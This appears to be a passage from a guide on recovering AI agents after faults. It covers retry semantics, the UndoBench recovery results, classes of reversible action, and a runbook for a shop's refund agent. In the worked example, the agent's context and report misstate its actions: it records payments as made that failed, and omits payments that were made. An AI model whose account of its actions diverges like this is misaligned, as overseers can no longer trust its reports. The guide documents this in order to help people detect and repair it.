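Software from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs an interrupted step again by default. For actions such as charging a card, a developer can select an at-most-once mode, but must also turn off retries to limit the step to a single attempt. The shop then risks a missing refund instead of a double one. For payments, that is usually the better risk, because a customer will complain about a missing payment but may not report a duplicate.

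### What UndoBench measures

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can finish a task correctly after a fault, mainly a lost reply. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether they can undo their actions. Each faulty run is paired with a fault-free run that has the same starting conditions, which separates agents that couldn't do the task from those that couldn't recover from the fault.

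The main test ran two small Llama models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database. The agents succeeded in 84% of the runs without a fault. When the reply to a completed action was lost, they succeeded in 47% of the runs whose matching fault-free run had succeeded. The gap was wider for two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79% of runs without a fault and recovered in 21% when the software simply repeated failed calls.

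The moment of the fault made a large difference for the newer models:

| When the fault occurred | Recovery with simple retries | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action changed anything | 78% | 12 |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 4 |
| After the change, before the reply | 21% | 12 |

Half-finished changes were the hardest to recover from. Checking before each retry raised the recovery rate from 0% to 26%, but all of that gain came from one task in which the agent could see the half-finished state and had a permitted way to complete it.

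These results are weaker evidence about the models' judgement than they appear. In the simple-retry condition, the software repeated any failed call up to three times, which is bound to cause duplicates when a reply is lost and the service accepts them. Li found the same when he added automatic retries to his harness, which cut the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise repeated requests, the newer models recovered in 97% of the runs they were able to complete. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 12 tasks, but this last improvement is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

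We still don't know whether an agent that can do a task can also reverse it. Sah and colleagues left out restoring checkpoints and taking compensating actions, the two methods that would have come closest to testing this. They couldn't restore checkpoints for remote payment and cloud services, and to take compensating actions, the agents would have needed a prepared reverse for each step.

### Which actions can be undone

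Waghmare and Sufi (2026) studied reversal more directly in *Can You Undo It?*, sorting actions by what it would take to repair them. The examples in the table apply these classes to the shop.

| Class | What repair requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier value that nobody outside has seen changed | A wrong internal note on an order |
| Compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable result at a known cost | Unspent store credit on the wrong account |
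| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | $380 on a stranger's card |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it | An e-mail that shows one customer another's address |

One list of 536 tools classes 203 as changing something, and labels 115 of these irreversible and only 31 restorable. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. One of the list's two authors reviewed a sample, agreed with about half of the labels, and rated most of the other tools as harder to undo than labeled. The counts are rough, but they give little support to a plan that relies on undoing mistakes later.

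Undoing an agent's change can also erase work that someone has done on the same item since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, changed the file again themselves, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In Git, which records a project's history, the usual undo command removed a colleague's later entry from the history and left the agent's mistake in place.

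The safer method is to undo one change at a time, and only if the affected data hasn't changed since. If the refund agent changed a customer's address by mistake, the harness should restore the old address only if the record still holds the address the agent wrote. If the customer has corrected it in the meantime, the harness leaves the record as it is and a clerk reviews the case.

### After a stop or a failure

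Suppose the clerk has stopped the agent at noon, as in the previous section. Before anyone starts it again, she and the developer can work through these steps:

1. **Let pending requests settle.** A payment may still be on its way, so a list made in the first minute can be incomplete. The agent and its queue stay stopped until the payment service shows no open requests.
2. **List what the agent did, using the services' own records.** The payment service, the e-mail server and the order database each have a log. If the agent has its own access keys, the clerk can separate its actions from everyone else's.
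3. **Compare that list with the agent's context and the harness's saved entries.** Differences can run in both directions, because the agent may have paid without recording it or recorded a payment that failed.
4. **Reverse or compensate.** Each repair is itself an action with an external effect, so it needs its own key, and a person should approve it.
5. **Correct the context.** The developer removes or marks the false entries and adds the true state with its source, including in any summary, notes or rules file that the agent will read again.
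6. **Resume under closer review.** The clerk approves the first few payments herself, and the harness reads the live records again before each one.

For four of the morning's complaints, the comparison might look like this:

| Order | Agent's context | Payment service's record | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471, kettle | "Timed out", then "paid" | Two payments of $38 | Ask the customer to return $38, or write it off |
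| 4417, coffee machine | "Paid" | $380 to the wrong customer | Ask the bank to recover it, and pay the right customer what she is owed |
| 4502, toaster | "Paid" | $25, rejected by the bank | Pay $25 and correct the confirmation e-mail |
| 4510, lamp | No entry | $60 paid before a restore | Record the payment so the agent doesn't repeat it |

The agent's report would have shown only the timeout. The other three problems appear only when someone reads the payment service's record, and the toaster customer has also received an e-mail that nobody can unsend. A second message apologizing is compensation because it improves the result without undoing anything.

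The fifth step is easy to skip once the money has been corrected, but the mistake can recur if "order 4417" stays in the context as the kettle customer's order. Removing the false entry works better than adding a correction at the end, because a correction leaves two conflicting statements in the context on every later turn. The developer should still keep the original record elsewhere so that the shop can investigate what happened.

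### When to start afresh

Resuming makes sense when the run contains a lot of good work and the error is in a known place. For example, if a coding agent has spent six hours on a program and misread one test result, the run is worth repairing.

A new run is better when the error has spread through the context and nobody can tell which later entries depend on it, or when the context holds enough of the agent's own mistakes for self-conditioning to be a risk. Restoring an earlier checkpoint often isn't enough in such cases. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 failed runs the fault was in a plan or a policy, which a restored agent would carry out again. The developer has to change the instructions or the plan before either a restored run or a new one is likely to do better.

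Restarting a complaint is mostly an easy choice for the refund agent, because a refund takes about five model calls, which is less work than having someone inspect and repair the context. But a new run, like a restored one, has no record of earlier payments. The harness must give it the list from the second step, and the payment tool must use the same key as before, or the customer with the cracked kettle will receive a third $38 payment.
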